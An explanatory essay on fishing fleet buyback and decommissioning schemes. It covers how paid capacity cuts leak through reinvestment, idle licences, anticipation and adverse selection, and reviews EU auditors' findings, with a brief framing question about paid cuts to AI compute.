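# Fishing vessel and licence buybacks: how paid capacity cuts leak, and whether paid cuts in AI compute would too

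## How fishing buybacks work and what counts as leakage

A fishing buyback pays owners to give up a fishing vessel, a fishing licence, or both. If owners must scrap the vessel or permanently stop fishing with it, officials often call the buyback a decommissioning scheme. Governments use buybacks when a fleet can catch far more fish than the stock can sustain, and have run them in Europe, North America, Australia and East Asia, some since the early 1970s. In 2005 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spent about $430 million on buybacks, or 7 per cent of all government transfers to their fishing industries, according to the OECD's *Reducing Fishing Capacity* (2009).

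A buyback pays for a reduction that officials can measure in boats or kilowatts of engine power. They have more difficulty judging how much of that reduction will last, because the fishers who stay, and sometimes those who took the money, respond to the scheme. A government that paid owners to give up AI compute (the specialised chips and electricity companies use to train and run AI models) would also have to ask how much of the reduction would last.

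Fishing capacity is the amount a fleet could catch if its owners used it fully. Gréboval and Munro, in *Overcapitalization and Excess Capacity in World Fisheries*, break it into the number of boats, their size, their technical efficiency and the time each could spend fishing. Officials can count boats and measure hulls fairly easily, but efficiency is much harder to measure, and this causes much of the trouble with buybacks.

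### Why a fleet outgrows its fish

A fish in the sea belongs to whoever lands it first, so a fisher who catches less mostly leaves more for rivals. In an open-access fishery, where anyone may fish, boats keep joining until they have depleted the stock and competed away the profit. Managers usually respond first by setting a total catch limit for the season and closing the fishery once the fleet reaches it. An enforced limit protects the fish but doesn't divide the catch among the boats, which leads to a "race to fish" as each crew tries to land as much as it can before the closure.

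Suppose 100 identical boats race for shares of a 10,000-tonne catch limit. Each lands 100 tonnes over a 120-day season and earns $1,000 a tonne after fuel and crew. One owner could buy a bigger engine that would let her catch fish 20 per cent faster and would cost $12,000 a year. She would land nearly 120 tonnes and take in almost $20,000 more, so she buys it. Each of the other boats loses about 0.2 tonnes, which nobody notices. But the other 99 owners have the same reason to buy the engine. Once they all have it, each boat is back at 100 tonnes, the season closes after 100 days, and the fleet is spending $1.2 million a year for no extra fish. No owner would gain by keeping the old engine, because the last boat with one would land about 83.5 tonnes, giving up $16,500 to save $12,000.

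Economists call this capital stuffing. Gréboval and Munro stress that the spending is rational for the vessel owner although it adds nothing to the total harvest, and that the resulting surplus can last indefinitely. A factory owner with too much plant will eventually shrink it, but a fishing fleet has no single owner to do so. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Slowing the race to fish*, likewise describe competitors overinvesting in vessels and vessel size.

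Under limited entry, a government stops issuing new licences but does not control how much each holder catches or invests. It would have changed nothing in the engine example, since no new boat arrived. Governments also tend to adopt it late. Read and Buck (1997), in *Commercial Fishing*, a briefing for the US Congress, found that many American fisheries had restricted entry only after the fleet had outgrown the stock, or had let in almost anyone with a claim. Some had so much excess capacity that managers could hardly tell them from open-access fisheries. British Columbia limited entry to its salmon fishery in 1969 and added a buyback. A decade later the fleet clearly had fewer boats, but its capacity may have grown by half, according to an estimate that Gréboval and Munro cite.

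### What a catch limit changes

The harm surplus boats do depends on whether a catch limit binds, meaning that it stops the fleet from catching more. Without a binding limit, the extra boats catch more fish. When a limit does bind, 100 boats land the same tonnage as 60, but the surplus raises costs because vessels are tied up for months, owners buy engines they don't need, and crews foul one another's gear. Gréboval and Munro measure the surplus by dividing the catch managers want by the catch the fleet could take. If the limit is 10,000 tonnes and the fleet could land 16,000, the ratio is 0.625, and any ratio below one means the fleet has excess capacity.

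The fish are still at some risk even then, because owners who are losing money press for higher limits and a big fleet is harder to police. A very large fleet can catch so much so quickly that enforcement starts to fail, although Read and Buck observe that any amount of capacity is in theory compatible with a sustainable fishery if managers enforce the quotas strictly.

A buyback can meet one aim and miss another. *Fisheries buybacks* (Squires, 2010) lists many purposes, the most common being profit, conservation and relief for people in a failing industry. Under a binding catch limit, removing boats raises profit because fewer owners share the same catch, but it may do very little for the stock. Paying a retiring owner for a worn-out boat helps that owner even if the fleet loses almost no catching power. *Buybacks in Fisheries* (Squires, Joseph and Groves, 2006) points out that crew seldom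 gain directly.

Individual transferable quotas (ITQs) are meant to end the race for fish by giving each holder a tradable right to a fixed share of the total catch. The owner with the engine would hold 1 per cent, or 100 tonnes, whether she landed it in 100 days or 200, and a faster boat would not entitle her to more. High-cost owners can also sell their quota to low-cost ones and leave without any public payment. After Australia introduced ITQs for southern bluefin tuna, the number of quota holders fell by 55 per cent in four years, a result Gréboval and Munro take from the economist Quentin Grafton. They doubt that ITQs suit every fishery, particularly tropical inshore ones with many species and little data. Where ITQs work, they think a buyback can also help. Under limited entry alone, expected profits raise the price of the licences the government still has to buy, whereas under ITQs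 they raise the price of quota instead and owners have much less reason to rebuild capacity.

### The steps of a buyback

Before a buyback begins, officials need to know which boats and licences belong to the fishery, how big the boats are, and usually what each has caught. The European Union launched its first two fleet programmes before it had a vessel register, and the lack of common units for measuring boats hampered monitoring, according to the book chapter *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*. Officials also have to keep new capacity from replacing the boats that leave. The US Code's *Transition to sustainable fisheries* (2017) allows the federal government to run a scheme only where the management plan bars new entrants, applies "practicable restrictions on vessel upgrades" and sets a catch limit or some equivalent trigger for closing the fishery.

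A buyback can buy the licence, the boat, or both. A licence usually costs less than a boat, so a given budget can cancel more licences than it can scrap boats. But the cheapest licences tend to belong to people who hardly fish, and a boat without its licence can still fish somewhere else. Buying only the boat is no better if the owner can put the licence on another vessel, perhaps a more productive one. Buying both costs the most, but it keeps the boat from fishing elsewhere and the licence from moving to another vessel.

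Officials can set the price by appraisal or make a fixed offer, but the most common method is a reverse auction, in which owners name the sum they would accept and the buyer takes the best-value offers. Under the US rules, officials divide each asking price by a measure of the bidder's productivity, then accept offers from the lowest ratio upwards until the money runs out. If that measure is past revenue, an owner who asks $400,000 and used to land $500,000 of fish a year ranks ahead of one who asks $200,000 and used to land $100,000. Paying by the ton of hull would instead attract less efficient owners, who give up less profit for the same payment. The US rules also make bids irrevocable. Squires and colleagues recommend this to deter speculators from tying up the budget with offers they do not mean to honour.

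The buyback then has to retire both the boat and its fishing rights. US officials may pay a vessel owner who surrenders the permit for permanent cancellation and either scraps the boat or accepts a title restriction that bars it from fishing anywhere, including foreign waters and the high seas. They may also pay for the permit alone, in which case the owner keeps the boat.

Taxpayers usually pay for buybacks. Holland, Steiner and Warlick note in *Can vessel buybacks pay off* that in a few cases a loan funds the buyback and the remaining fleet repays it. American law allows a levy of up to 5 per cent of the landed value of the catch if permit holders approve it in a referendum.

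The 2003 buyback of Pacific coast groundfish trawlers combined most of these features. Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026), in *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?*, report that 108 owners bid. Officials ranked them by past revenue per dollar asked and accepted 91, at a cost of $46 million. Public funds covered $10 million, and the rest was a 30-year loan that the remaining fleet repays through fees on its landings. Managers also set a control date, a cut-off for earning future rights, so only fishing up to 2003 would count towards the quota shares they planned to hand out later. Owners who stayed therefore could not win a bigger share by fishing harder after the others left.

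### Deadweight and leakage

Some of the money in any scheme goes to deadweight, which is payment for capacity that would have left or stayed idle anyway. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* describes several buybacks in which the boats sold were older and less productive than the rest of the fleet, and many of their owners were close to retirement. The payments brought forward exits that were already coming and gave sellers a better price than they could otherwise have got. The chapter also reports an anecdote from Norway, where boat owners dropped a preliminary plan to finance their own buyback when they learned that the government would pay. If the story is right, public money paid for a reduction that the industry might have funded itself.

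Leakage is a different kind of loss, the part of a real reduction that responses to the scheme later undo. It happens most simply through latent capacity, meaning licences and boats that are used little or not at all but could lawfully start fishing. When a buyback shrinks the fleet, catch rates improve and an idle licence becomes worth using. A seller can take a good price for an active boat, then buy an idle licence for far less and return to fishing. Read and Buck report that many sellers did so in earlier North American schemes. The GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2000), a study by Congress's audit office that included a survey of New England sellers, also discusses returning fishers. Idle licences are hard to classify, because paying to cancel one is deadweight if it would have stayed unused but money well spent if the buyback would otherwise have brought it into use. The OECD advises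 governments to target both active and latent capacity.

Capacity creep is growth in the catching ability of the remaining boats while the official measure of capacity stays flat or falls. Britain in the 1990s gave every boat a score, its length times its breadth in metres plus 0.45 times its engine power in kilowatts. An owner could buy another boat's licence, scrap that boat and put its score, less a 10 per cent penalty, towards a new boat. The score left out depth, so making a boat deeper added tonnage without raising its score. In an example that Gréboval and Munro borrow, a 60-ton boat and a 200-ton boat are scrapped, and their combined score allows one new boat of about 480 tons, almost 85 per cent more tonnage than before, even after the penalty. By then the government had spent about £25 million on buybacks and found that the fleet's tonnage and horsepower were rising.

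Many authors, including the OECD and Strabo and colleagues, use "effort creep" to mean improvements in gear, technology and fishing practices. Others use it to mean sellers returning to fishing. The difference matters because a ban on re-entry doesn't stop owners from fitting better engines. "Capacity creep" is a safer name for the technical improvements.

An expected buyback undermines capacity cuts before any money is paid, because it sets a minimum value for the boat. This gives the owner a reason to invest, stay in the fishery, or keep renewing a licence he does not use. Economists have modelled this effect formally, and it is partly why the OECD wants buybacks to be one-off.

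Spillover is the movement of sellers, boats or money into another fishery or country. When Italy bought out its swordfish driftnetters, other nations fishing the same Mediterranean stock expanded, according to Squires and colleagues. Gréboval and Munro call policies that push boats from one overfished stock to another "Beggar My Neighbour's Fisheries". Whether spillover cancels out a buyback depends on which fisheries are counted, because the buyback may reduce fishing as intended in the fishery that paid for it while the world's fleet stays the same size.

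### The fleet that would have existed

It is tempting to judge a buyback by comparing the fleet before and after. That comparison can mislead badly in either direction.

Suppose a buyback scraps 30 boats from a fleet of 100 equal boats. Over the next ten years, better engines and electronics make each boat 20 per cent more capable, as they would have done without the buyback, so the remaining 70 fish like 84 of the original boats. Better profits also bring idle licences back into use, adding the equivalent of 16 more. The fleet's catching power is then back at 100, but it would have been 120 without the buyback, so the scheme has still reduced it by 20. Comparing only the two dates would miss this reduction and make the scheme look like a complete failure. The 30 scrapped boats would by now have been equivalent to 36, so leakage has offset 16 of those 36, a little under half.

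Now suppose that low fish prices would have driven 20 of the 100 boats out of the fleet without a buyback. The government buys and scraps 30 boats, including those 20, and 5 boats' worth of capacity leaks back. The fleet falls to 75, compared with 80 if there had been no buyback. Of the 30 boats the government paid for, 20 would have left anyway (deadweight), 5 were offset by leakage, and 5 were a lasting reduction.

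By this test, leakage includes only the extra investment that the buyback itself causes, such as when the remaining owners spend their higher profits on bigger engines. Ordinary technical progress does not count, even if it greatly increases the fleet's catching power. The two are hard to separate because nobody can observe the fleet that would have existed without the buyback. Researchers have to estimate it from what they can observe, such as ports or fleets that the buyback affected less.

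## What economic models predict

Economists have modelled how owners respond to a buyback based on what each stands to gain. They mainly predict that owners who stay will spend much of their gain on more catching power, and that owners who expect a buyback will build or keep boats in order to be paid.

### Reinvestment by the owners who stay

Besides a boat, a fisher needs fuel, crew, gear, electronics and time at sea, and a buyback usually limits none of these other inputs. *Fishery Buy-Back Programmes and Economic Welfare* (Campbell 1989) models a buyback as a restriction on some inputs, which reduces fishing by making it more expensive, and applies the model to the Tasmanian rock lobster fishery.

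Campbell and Lindner (1989), in *The Production of Fishing Effort and the Economic Performance of Licence Limitation*, worked out when limiting the number of boats is effective. Fishing effort may fall by a smaller percentage than the number of boats. The remaining effort may also cost more than necessary, because the fleet uses too few boats and too much of every other input. Both problems get worse when fishers can easily substitute other inputs for boats, and when boats are a small share of total cost.

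Suppose a buyback removes 30 per cent of a fleet's boats, and the remaining owners keep the fleet's total spending on gear, fuel and crew the same. If each boat can't use any more gear or crew, effort falls by the full 30 per cent. Economists often assume instead that other inputs can partly replace boats. In the common Cobb–Douglas formula, effort equals boats to the power *s* times all other inputs to the power 1 − *s*, where *s* is boats' share of total cost. Effort then falls by 25 per cent if boats make up 80 per cent of the cost, but by only 7 per cent if they make up 20 per cent.

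Campbell and Lindner conclude that a buyback comes close to the ideal policy where other inputs can't easily replace boats, or where boats make up most of the cost of fishing. They also find that it works better where the economic pressure to fish the stock hard is modest. Governments, however, mostly turn to buybacks where that pressure is severe.

Weninger and McConnell (2000), in *Buyback programs in commercial fisheries*, modelled owners as rivals in a fishery with a total catch limit (a Cournot model). Each owner decides how much to invest given what the others have invested, and the fleet settles when no owner wants to change their investment. They compared where the fleet settles before and after a buyback.

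A simple model of a race for fish shows how little a buyback may reduce a fleet's total spending on catching power. Suppose the annual catch is worth $10 million, and each owner's share of it equals her share of that spending. With 100 owners, each ends up spending $99,000 a year and keeps a profit of $1,000. A buyback then removes 50 of them. At first, the remaining owners still spend $99,000 each but take in $200,000. An extra dollar of catching power would now bring an owner almost two dollars of fish, all of it taken from the other boats, so everyone spends more, until each owner spends $196,000 a year. The fleet has half as many owners, but its total spending has fallen only from $9.9 million to $9.8 million, and profit per owner has settled at $4,000. The remaining owners' extra spending counts as leakage because the buyback caused it.

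Real owners can't rebuild so freely. Weninger and McConnell find that the net gain depends on how much of the removed capital the remaining owners can replace, how quickly, and whether investment is reversible. Speed matters a great deal in the example, where the fleet makes about $5 million a year until the new engines arrive and $200,000 a year afterwards. Irreversible investment tends to reduce the gain. If a boat has no use outside the fishery, scrapping it saves its upkeep but recovers none of its price, and the remaining owners then buy new equipment to do what the scrapped boat could already do. Weninger and McConnell expect a net gain only under exceptional technological and capital-market conditions. They illustrate the model with British Columbia's Pacific Salmon Revitalization Plan.

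Their prediction applies to fisheries where boats still race for a common catch limit, not to those with ITQs.

### Buybacks that owners see coming

In a 1998 study for the World Bank, Matteo Milazzo counted buybacks among the subsidies that help conservation. Critics replied that fishing capacity tended to return afterwards, which would make buybacks useless but fairly harmless. Clark, Munro and Sumaila went further in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* (2005), arguing that once owners come to expect buybacks, the payments will generally harm both the fishery's economic performance and the fish.

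In a toy example, a boat costs 100 and earns, over its lifetime, 200 minus the number of boats in the fleet, so a boat in a fleet of 60 would earn 140. People keep adding boats as long as a boat earns more than it costs, so the fleet grows to 100. Now suppose everyone knows that the government will later pick 30 boats at random and pay each owner 130 more than the earnings she gives up. In a fleet of 130, each boat earns only 70, but its 30 in 130 chance of the extra 130 is worth another 30. The total again equals the boat's cost of 100, so the fleet grows to 130. The government then buys back 30 boats, which leaves 100, the same number as without the buyback.

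The owners are no richer on average either. The government paid a premium of 3,900, but 3,000 of this went into building 30 boats that it then scrapped. The other 900 only offset lost earnings, because the 130 crowded boats earn 9,100 in total, instead of the 10,000 that 100 boats would have earned.

A less certain buyback does some of the same damage. If people think it has an even chance of happening, about 117 boats enter. If it goes ahead, the fleet falls to 87, so only 13 of the 30 purchases are a real reduction. If the government cancels it, the fishery has 17 more boats than if nobody had mentioned a buyback. These figures ignore the gains to owners who stay in the less crowded fishery, which would draw in still more boats.

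Munro and Sumaila (2002), in *The impact of subsidies upon fisheries management and sustainability*, worked through an earlier version of the argument in dollars, with those gains included. They assume that boats never wear out and have no resale value. An owner who can't sell her boat keeps fishing as long as the catch covers fuel and crew, so surplus boats stay in the fishery. If she could sell it for what she paid, she would leave as soon as profits fell, and the surplus would disappear by itself.

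The model fishery has a catch limit of 10,000 tonnes a year, worth $1,000 a tonne. A boat costs $500,000, catches a tonne a day and costs $500 a day to run. The fleet therefore makes an operating profit of $5 million a year however many boats share the catch, and 50 boats could land all of it in a 200-day season. At 10 per cent interest, $5 million a year for ever, starting now, is worth $55 million. People build boats until they have spent that much, which gives a fleet of 110. The 60 surplus boats are a waste of $30 million.

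Suppose that after ten years the government unexpectedly buys out 60 boats, cutting the fleet to 50. Each boat in the smaller fleet would earn $100,000 a year and be worth $1.1 million, so no owner will sell for less. The government spends $66 million, and every owner is $600,000 better off whether she sells or stays. None of the $30 million spent on the surplus boats is recovered, because they already exist and have no other use. The buyback helps only if managers were having trouble enforcing the catch limit.

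If people see the buyback coming from the start, the $1.1 million is worth about $424,000 to them on the day they order a boat. A $500,000 boat then effectively costs them $76,000. The fishery's profits up to the time of the buyback are worth $35.7 million, and at $76,000 each that pays for about 471 boats. (Munro and Sumaila give 476, because of a small arithmetical slip.) They concede that the example exaggerates by giving owners perfect foresight. Applying the same equation to owners who are less sure shows how much the result depends on certainty:

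| Chance people give the buyback | Boats built | Days needed to land the catch | Spent on surplus boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 91 | $30 million |
| One in four | 127 | 79 | $39 million |
| One in two | 158 | 63 | $54 million |
| Certain | 471 | 21 | $210 million |

Even a one-in-four chance of a buyback makes matters worse, but the fleet reaches 471 boats only if a buyback is nearly certain and the government has no spending limit. Cutting the fleet from 471 boats to 50 at $1.1 million each would cost about $463 million, in a fishery that makes $5 million a year. A real government would refuse to pay long before the cost got that high, and people ordering boats would know it. A fixed budget, like the 30 purchases in the toy example, limits the number of boats a buyback can attract.

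The boom in this model also depends on money from outside the fishery. Suppose the 50 owners who stayed had to repay the whole cost of buying out the other 60. The price would then settle at $500,000, which is what a seller's boat cost her. An owner who stayed would also end up with $500,000, since she would have a boat worth $1.1 million and a debt of $600,000. Nobody would build an extra boat, because neither selling nor staying would return more than it cost to build.

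### Why owners may not believe a promise to stop

A government could try to prevent the boom by promising never to buy boats. Before any surplus exists, this is the best policy, because nobody will build a boat in the hope of selling it to the government. But once 60 surplus boats are racing the rest, owners are asking for help, managers are struggling to hold the catch limit, and a buyback looks better than doing nothing. People who foresee this will build the boats despite the promise. Economists call a policy time-consistent if the government will still want to follow it when the time comes, and a promise of no buybacks often is not.

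The idea comes from macroeconomics, and *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* cites the paper that made it famous, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (1977). *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) describes the same problem with environmental taxes. A government sets a high carbon tax so that firms will invest in low-carbon technology. Once they have invested, it can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win an election. Firms that expect this won't invest, whereas in fishing the same problem leads to too much investment in boats. Hepburn and colleagues propose delegating the decision, a remedy adapted from monetary policy.

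Munro and Sumaila's example doesn't explain why the government gives in. By the time the government buys the surplus boats, their owners have already paid for them, and in the model scrapping them saves nothing. The temptation must have another source, such as lobbying by owners or fear of losing control of the catch. A government that could resist the lobbying and enforce its catch limit would have little reason to break its promise.

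Few owners will believe a government that has already broken a promise not to hold another buyback. Munro and Sumaila accept that a first buyback may surprise owners, but they doubt that later ones will. Capacity that returned slowly after the first round would then return much faster, because owners would expect another. The OECD's *Draft Report on Capacity Adjustment* (2007) warns that when funding is continuous, the prices of boats and licences rise to reflect expected future profits, so each later round costs the government more.

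Individual transferable quotas (ITQs) might solve this problem because they end the race for fish. Munro and Sumaila thought that subsidies would do little harm in a well-run ITQ fishery if the government kept firm control of the total catch. Clark, Munro and colleagues (2007) were more cautious, concluding in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* that replacing limited entry with ITQs can't be relied on to remove the time-consistency problem completely.

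However, people may expect the ITQs too. Governments often introduce them only after a surplus has appeared, and may give the quota free to whoever is already fishing. Quota is worth money, so people have a reason to be in the fishery when it is given out. Suppose everyone knows that after ten years the government will divide the $5 million fishery's catch equally among the boats present, with no buyback. The fishery's profits are still worth $55 million in total, so people still build 110 boats. If they also expected the government to buy out the surplus, they would build more.

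Clark and colleagues suggest that governments may need to combine fishing rights with taxes, which would take some of the profit that attracts people to fishing. Managers can also set a control date, as they did on the Pacific coast, so that people who enter the fishery later earn no quota. This works only if managers announce the date before people rush to enter, and if people believe managers will stick to it.

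### What owners know and officials don't

The entry models assume that all boats are alike and that officials know exactly what they are buying. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* considers what happens when owners know more than officials do.

One predicted effect of buybacks is moral hazard, which arises when people behave differently because someone else will bear part of their losses and can't fully observe what they do. A buyback rescues the owner of a loss-making boat, who might otherwise have kept operating it for years or sold it at a heavy loss. If investors expect the government always to limit such losses, boats become a safer investment and cautious people put more money into them. Because the payment works like insurance, it can encourage building even if it is less than the boat cost, provided it comes in the bad years.

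The other result is adverse selection, which means that a deal mainly attracts the people the other side would least like to deal with. Owners know things that officials mostly don't, such as whether an engine is failing, how well a boat catches fish and when they plan to retire. In a bidding model the chapter describes, an owner's asking price equals the future profit she gives up, plus the cost of scrapping the boat, minus its salvage value. The owner of a bad boat gives up little profit, so she will accept an offer that owners of better boats refuse, and the worst boats are usually the first on offer.

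Suppose the owners of five boats would accept $50,000, $100,000, $150,000, $200,000 and $250,000. Officials know only that the average is $150,000, and they offer everyone $160,000. Only the owners of the three worst boats accept, and those boats are worth $100,000 on average. If officials then cut the offer to $110,000, they get only the two worst boats, and at $80,000 they get only the worst one. The chapter describes this as a coordination failure, in which officials expect poor boats and so offer little, which attracts only poor boats. It suggests raising the offer, holding several rounds, or asking owners for bids.

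Officials can also look for evidence of a boat's quality. An owner with a sound boat might offer to have a certified marine surveyor inspect it, and officials could assume that anyone who refuses an inspection has the worst kind of boat. Officials can also rank bids by past revenue, as they do in the US, to find out which boats catch fish.

Where adverse selection is strong, an expected buyback should mainly delay exits, and is less likely to lead to a wave of new boats. In Munro and Sumaila's model, a new boat is as easy to sell to the government as an old one. In a real auction, the owner of a new $500,000 boat may be competing with someone who will take $50,000 for a wreck, so few people would build a boat to sell that way. But the owner of the wreck might well put off scrapping it, and someone with an idle licence might keep renewing it, because waiting costs them so little.

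### What would count against the models

Clark, Munro and Sumaila's argument is strongest where anyone can still add a boat. Many governments have already capped licences by the time they consider a buyback, so people who expect one can respond only by buying a licence, upgrading a boat they own or putting off retirement. Weninger and McConnell's argument holds only if the race for fish continues and owners can upgrade their boats.

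The reinvestment prediction would fail in a fishery where boats still race for fish after a buyback if the remaining owners kept their higher profits for many years and bought no more catching power than owners in similar fleets without a buyback. Lasting profits under ITQs would not refute it. A rise in fishing power would not be enough to confirm it, since boats improve almost everywhere.

Timing is the most useful evidence of whether people anticipate buybacks. People who built their boats before anyone had reason to expect a buyback can't have built them to be bought out. If news of a coming buyback had no effect on entry, retirements or the price of eligible licences, that would be strong evidence against the models. A price rise would be harder to interpret, because licences also gain value when buyers expect a smaller fleet to be more profitable. Lending can also provide evidence.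 Munro and Sumaila cite Danish research that found banks offered easier credit for boats because of decommissioning payments.

Adverse selection is easier to check, provided officials have records of past catches. It predicts that the boats sold had been catching less than the boats that stayed, and that the gap is wider when officials pay by the ton of hull than when they rank bids by past revenue.

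## Audits of European Union decommissioning aid

The European Union has tried to shrink its fishing fleets since its common fisheries policy began in 1983. Until 2002, national ministers set each country targets for reducing its fleet. Officials also used the same programmes to modernise ageing boats, and *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* considers these aims to be in conflict. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011), the European Commission, the EU's executive, concluded in 2002 that the programmes had not stopped the fleet's real capacity from growing, and the EU dropped them.

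Under the rules that followed, each country had a ceiling on its fleet's total tonnage and engine power. The entry-exit rule required an owner adding a new boat to withdraw the same amount of capacity. If a government paid to scrap a boat, the country's ceiling fell by that boat's capacity, so nobody could replace it. The European Fisheries Fund offered €1.2 billion for adapting fleets between 2007 and 2013, including help with the cost of scrapping. The campaign group Oceana put the amount allocated to scrapping between 1994 and 2013 at €1.6 billion, according to the trade magazine World Fishing.

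The Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, examined the system in 2010. Its staff visited the Commission and seven member states: Denmark, Spain, France, Italy, Poland, Portugal and the United Kingdom. They looked at 126 projects, which had received €33.4 million from the fund for scrapping or modernising boats, and at 70 transactions in the EU's register of fishing vessels. The Court published the results in December 2011 as Special Report 12/2011.

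The Commission wanted to cut the fleet by 140,000 gross tons (GT, a measure of a boat's enclosed volume) by 2010, and the fleet shrank by 138,427 GT between the start of 2007 and the end of 2009. The auditors still judged the policy a failure. Many fish stocks remained depleted, and the auditors thought technical progress, which the Commission put at around 3 per cent a year, had more than made up for the lost tonnage. They also found that some payments had achieved very little.

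### Cod schemes and the boats they scrapped

Most of the French schemes accepted any boat with a special permit for the fishery concerned, whether or not it used the permit. A scheme for cod in the Celtic Sea, off southern Ireland, was only slightly stricter. It required cod, whiting, monkfish and megrim together to make up at least 25 per cent of the value of a boat's catch, so a boat could qualify without landing any cod. The auditors checked five boats that had left the fleet through the general cod scheme or the Celtic Sea one, and found that four had caught hardly any cod.

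| Scheme and years of catch | All fish landed (tonnes) | Cod landed (tonnes) | Cod as share of catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cod scheme, 2007–08 | 562.9 | 7.9 | 1.4% |
| Celtic Sea cod, 2006–08 | 446.9 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Celtic Sea cod, 2006–08 | 173.5 | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| Celtic Sea cod, 2006–08 | 406.2 | 1.5 | 0.4% |

Together, the four boats landed about 1,590 tonnes of fish, of which a little over 10 tonnes was cod. Scrapping them removed working boats and may have helped other species, but it can have done very little for cod unless their owners would otherwise have switched to catching it.

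In Poland, boats that mostly caught other fish could switch to cod. The government wanted to remove 6,000 GT from a cod fleet of 10,316 GT, but it let almost any Polish boat apply, including boats that mostly caught fish living near the surface. The Commission defended this choice. From 2009 to 2011 Poland handed out its cod quota by lottery, so two-thirds of its Baltic fleet had to stop catching cod each year, and practically any boat could win a place. If the government had paid to remove only the boats that held cod quota that year, others could have taken their places the next. The Commission agreed, however, that the main test in the French schemes was too loose, and said it would propose adding a check on what each boat had caught.

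England's plan covered only boats under 10 metres long. The auditors noted that these boats held less than 1 per cent of the English fleet's quota for the targeted stocks, so scrapping them could do little to balance the whole fleet with the fish available. The Commission replied that the scheme favoured boats with a strong record of catching stocks under pressure, and should considerably improve the balance among small boats. Both could be right, since the auditors were considering the whole English fleet and the Commission only its small boats.

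### Boats that had already stopped fishing

Deadweight is easiest to spot when a boat stops fishing before its owner applies for the money. The auditors reported on ten projects in each of France, Spain and the United Kingdom, and found that five of the thirty involved boats that had already stopped fishing before the application. The owners of those boats received a total of about €3.9 million.

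The most expensive case was a Spanish vessel that caught fire in South America in September 2007 and never fished again. The owner applied for scrapping aid the following June and received €1.6 million. The vessel met Spain's activity test because it had fished for more than 120 days in the year before the application. Another Spanish owner received about €781,000 for a boat that had been idle since May 2007. He applied in July 2008 with proof that it had fished in 2006 but no proof for 2007. France paid almost €1.3 million for a boat whose navigation licence had run out in 2006 and which needed a major refit before it could get another.

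One owner in England moved his boat's licence to another of his vessels six months before he applied for decommissioning aid. The scheme required a licence, so on officials' advice he licensed the boat again for nine days, then surrendered the licence and collected £14,000. Another English owner received about £172,000 for a boat that had been unseaworthy for months because its engine needed replacing.

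The Commission defended these payments by arguing that scrapping even an idle boat ensures that nobody can replace its capacity. Without the payment, the owner of the burnt-out Spanish boat might have used its tonnage to bring in a working boat under the entry-exit rule. In that case, the €1.6 million prevented some future fishing, but it prevented none if he would have given up fishing anyway and left the tonnage unused. The auditors could not establish what he would have done without the money.

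The way governments set prices made such cases more expensive. Most paid by tonnage. Spain offered about €527,000 for a 100 GT boat, whatever its condition. The auditors' cases are consistent with the prediction that such prices attract the worst boats, but they don't prove it, because nobody compared the catches of the scrapped boats with those of the boats that stayed. England asked owners for bids instead, but still bought two boats that were out of action.

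### Ceilings above the fleet

Lowering a country's ceiling after each paid exit keeps the capacity from coming back only if the fleet is close to the ceiling. By the end of 2009 the EU fleet had fallen to 90 per cent of the limit set by the entry-exit rule, so it could lawfully have grown by 198,000 GT, more than the reduction of the previous three years.

Further scrapping would not have closed the gap between the fleet and its ceiling. Suppose a country has a fleet of 90 units and a ceiling of 100, and pays to scrap 5 units. The fleet falls to 85 and the ceiling to 95, so there is still room for 10 more. The gap widens when owners leave without public money and nobody replaces their boats, because the fleet shrinks but the ceiling does not.

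Errors in the register gave fleets slightly more room to grow. France had wrongly recorded 87 of its 155 scrapped boats as leaving without aid. The United Kingdom had done the same with 62 of its 65 and still listed the other three as active. The ceilings should have fallen by the wrongly labelled boats' combined tonnage, about 5,800 GT, but had not.

The Commission replied that most countries still insisted on replacing capacity one for one and did not use the extra capacity the rules allowed. The auditors had shown that the fleet could grow back within the rules, but not that it was doing so. Some owners also held unused rights to add boats to the fleet. In the United Kingdom, these rights totalled 21,957 GT in October 2010, about a tenth of the fleet's size at the start of the programme.

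### Where the fishing rights and the money went

After a boat is scrapped, others may still catch its fish. The EU sets a total catch limit for each major stock and gives each country a share, or quota, which the country divides among its own boats. The scrapping rules removed a boat's licence but did not reduce the country's quota. France and Poland cancelled scrapped boats' fishing rights, while Denmark and Spain let some of them pass to other boats or fishers. A 2010 Scottish scheme went further and required owners to transfer their rights to other vessels.

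Suppose two boats have quotas of 100 tonnes each, and one owner scraps his boat in a buyback and sells his quota to the other. The remaining boat now lands 200 tonnes. The total catch is the same, but the fleet no longer has to pay for a second boat, so the buyback has raised profits without helping the stock. If the quotas were in days at sea instead of tonnes, the catch could rise, because the remaining boat might catch more per day than the scrapped one did.

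Owners who could sell their fishing rights were also paid twice, once by the government for giving up the vessel and once by the buyer of the rights. The auditors complained that countries ignored the second payment when they set their aid rates. The Commission answered that the rates reflected the value of the vessel, and that in the healthiest fisheries the chance to transfer rights persuaded owners to give up their boats.

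Denmark came closest to paying for new boats with scrapping money. In 2008, after fuel prices jumped, the EU introduced temporary rules with more generous aid. Denmark required owners who took scrapping aid under these rules to spend at least as much on modernising, building or importing boats. Of the 40 boats in the scheme, owners scrapped 34 and modernised 6. According to the auditors, owners also built 6 new boats and imported 4, partly with money from the scheme.

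The tonnage of actual boats rose by almost 16 per cent under the scheme, from 5,742 GT to 6,639 GT, but Danish officials reported that the scheme had cut capacity by 43 per cent. Their starting figure of 11,555 GT included 5,813 GT of "capacity rights", meaning permission to buy or import boats that the owners did not yet have.

The Commission accepted that the Danish rules broke the ban on subsidising new vessels, but said Denmark had shown that no EU aid went into building the six boats. This is hard to settle by tracing the aid, because an owner who receives aid for an old boat can spend more of his own money on a new one. The Commission also argued that tonnage had not really grown, because owners had to give up capacity elsewhere to get permission for their new boats. This counts as leakage if those capacity rights would otherwise have stayed unused, since the scheme then added actual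 tonnage, but not if other owners were about to use them.

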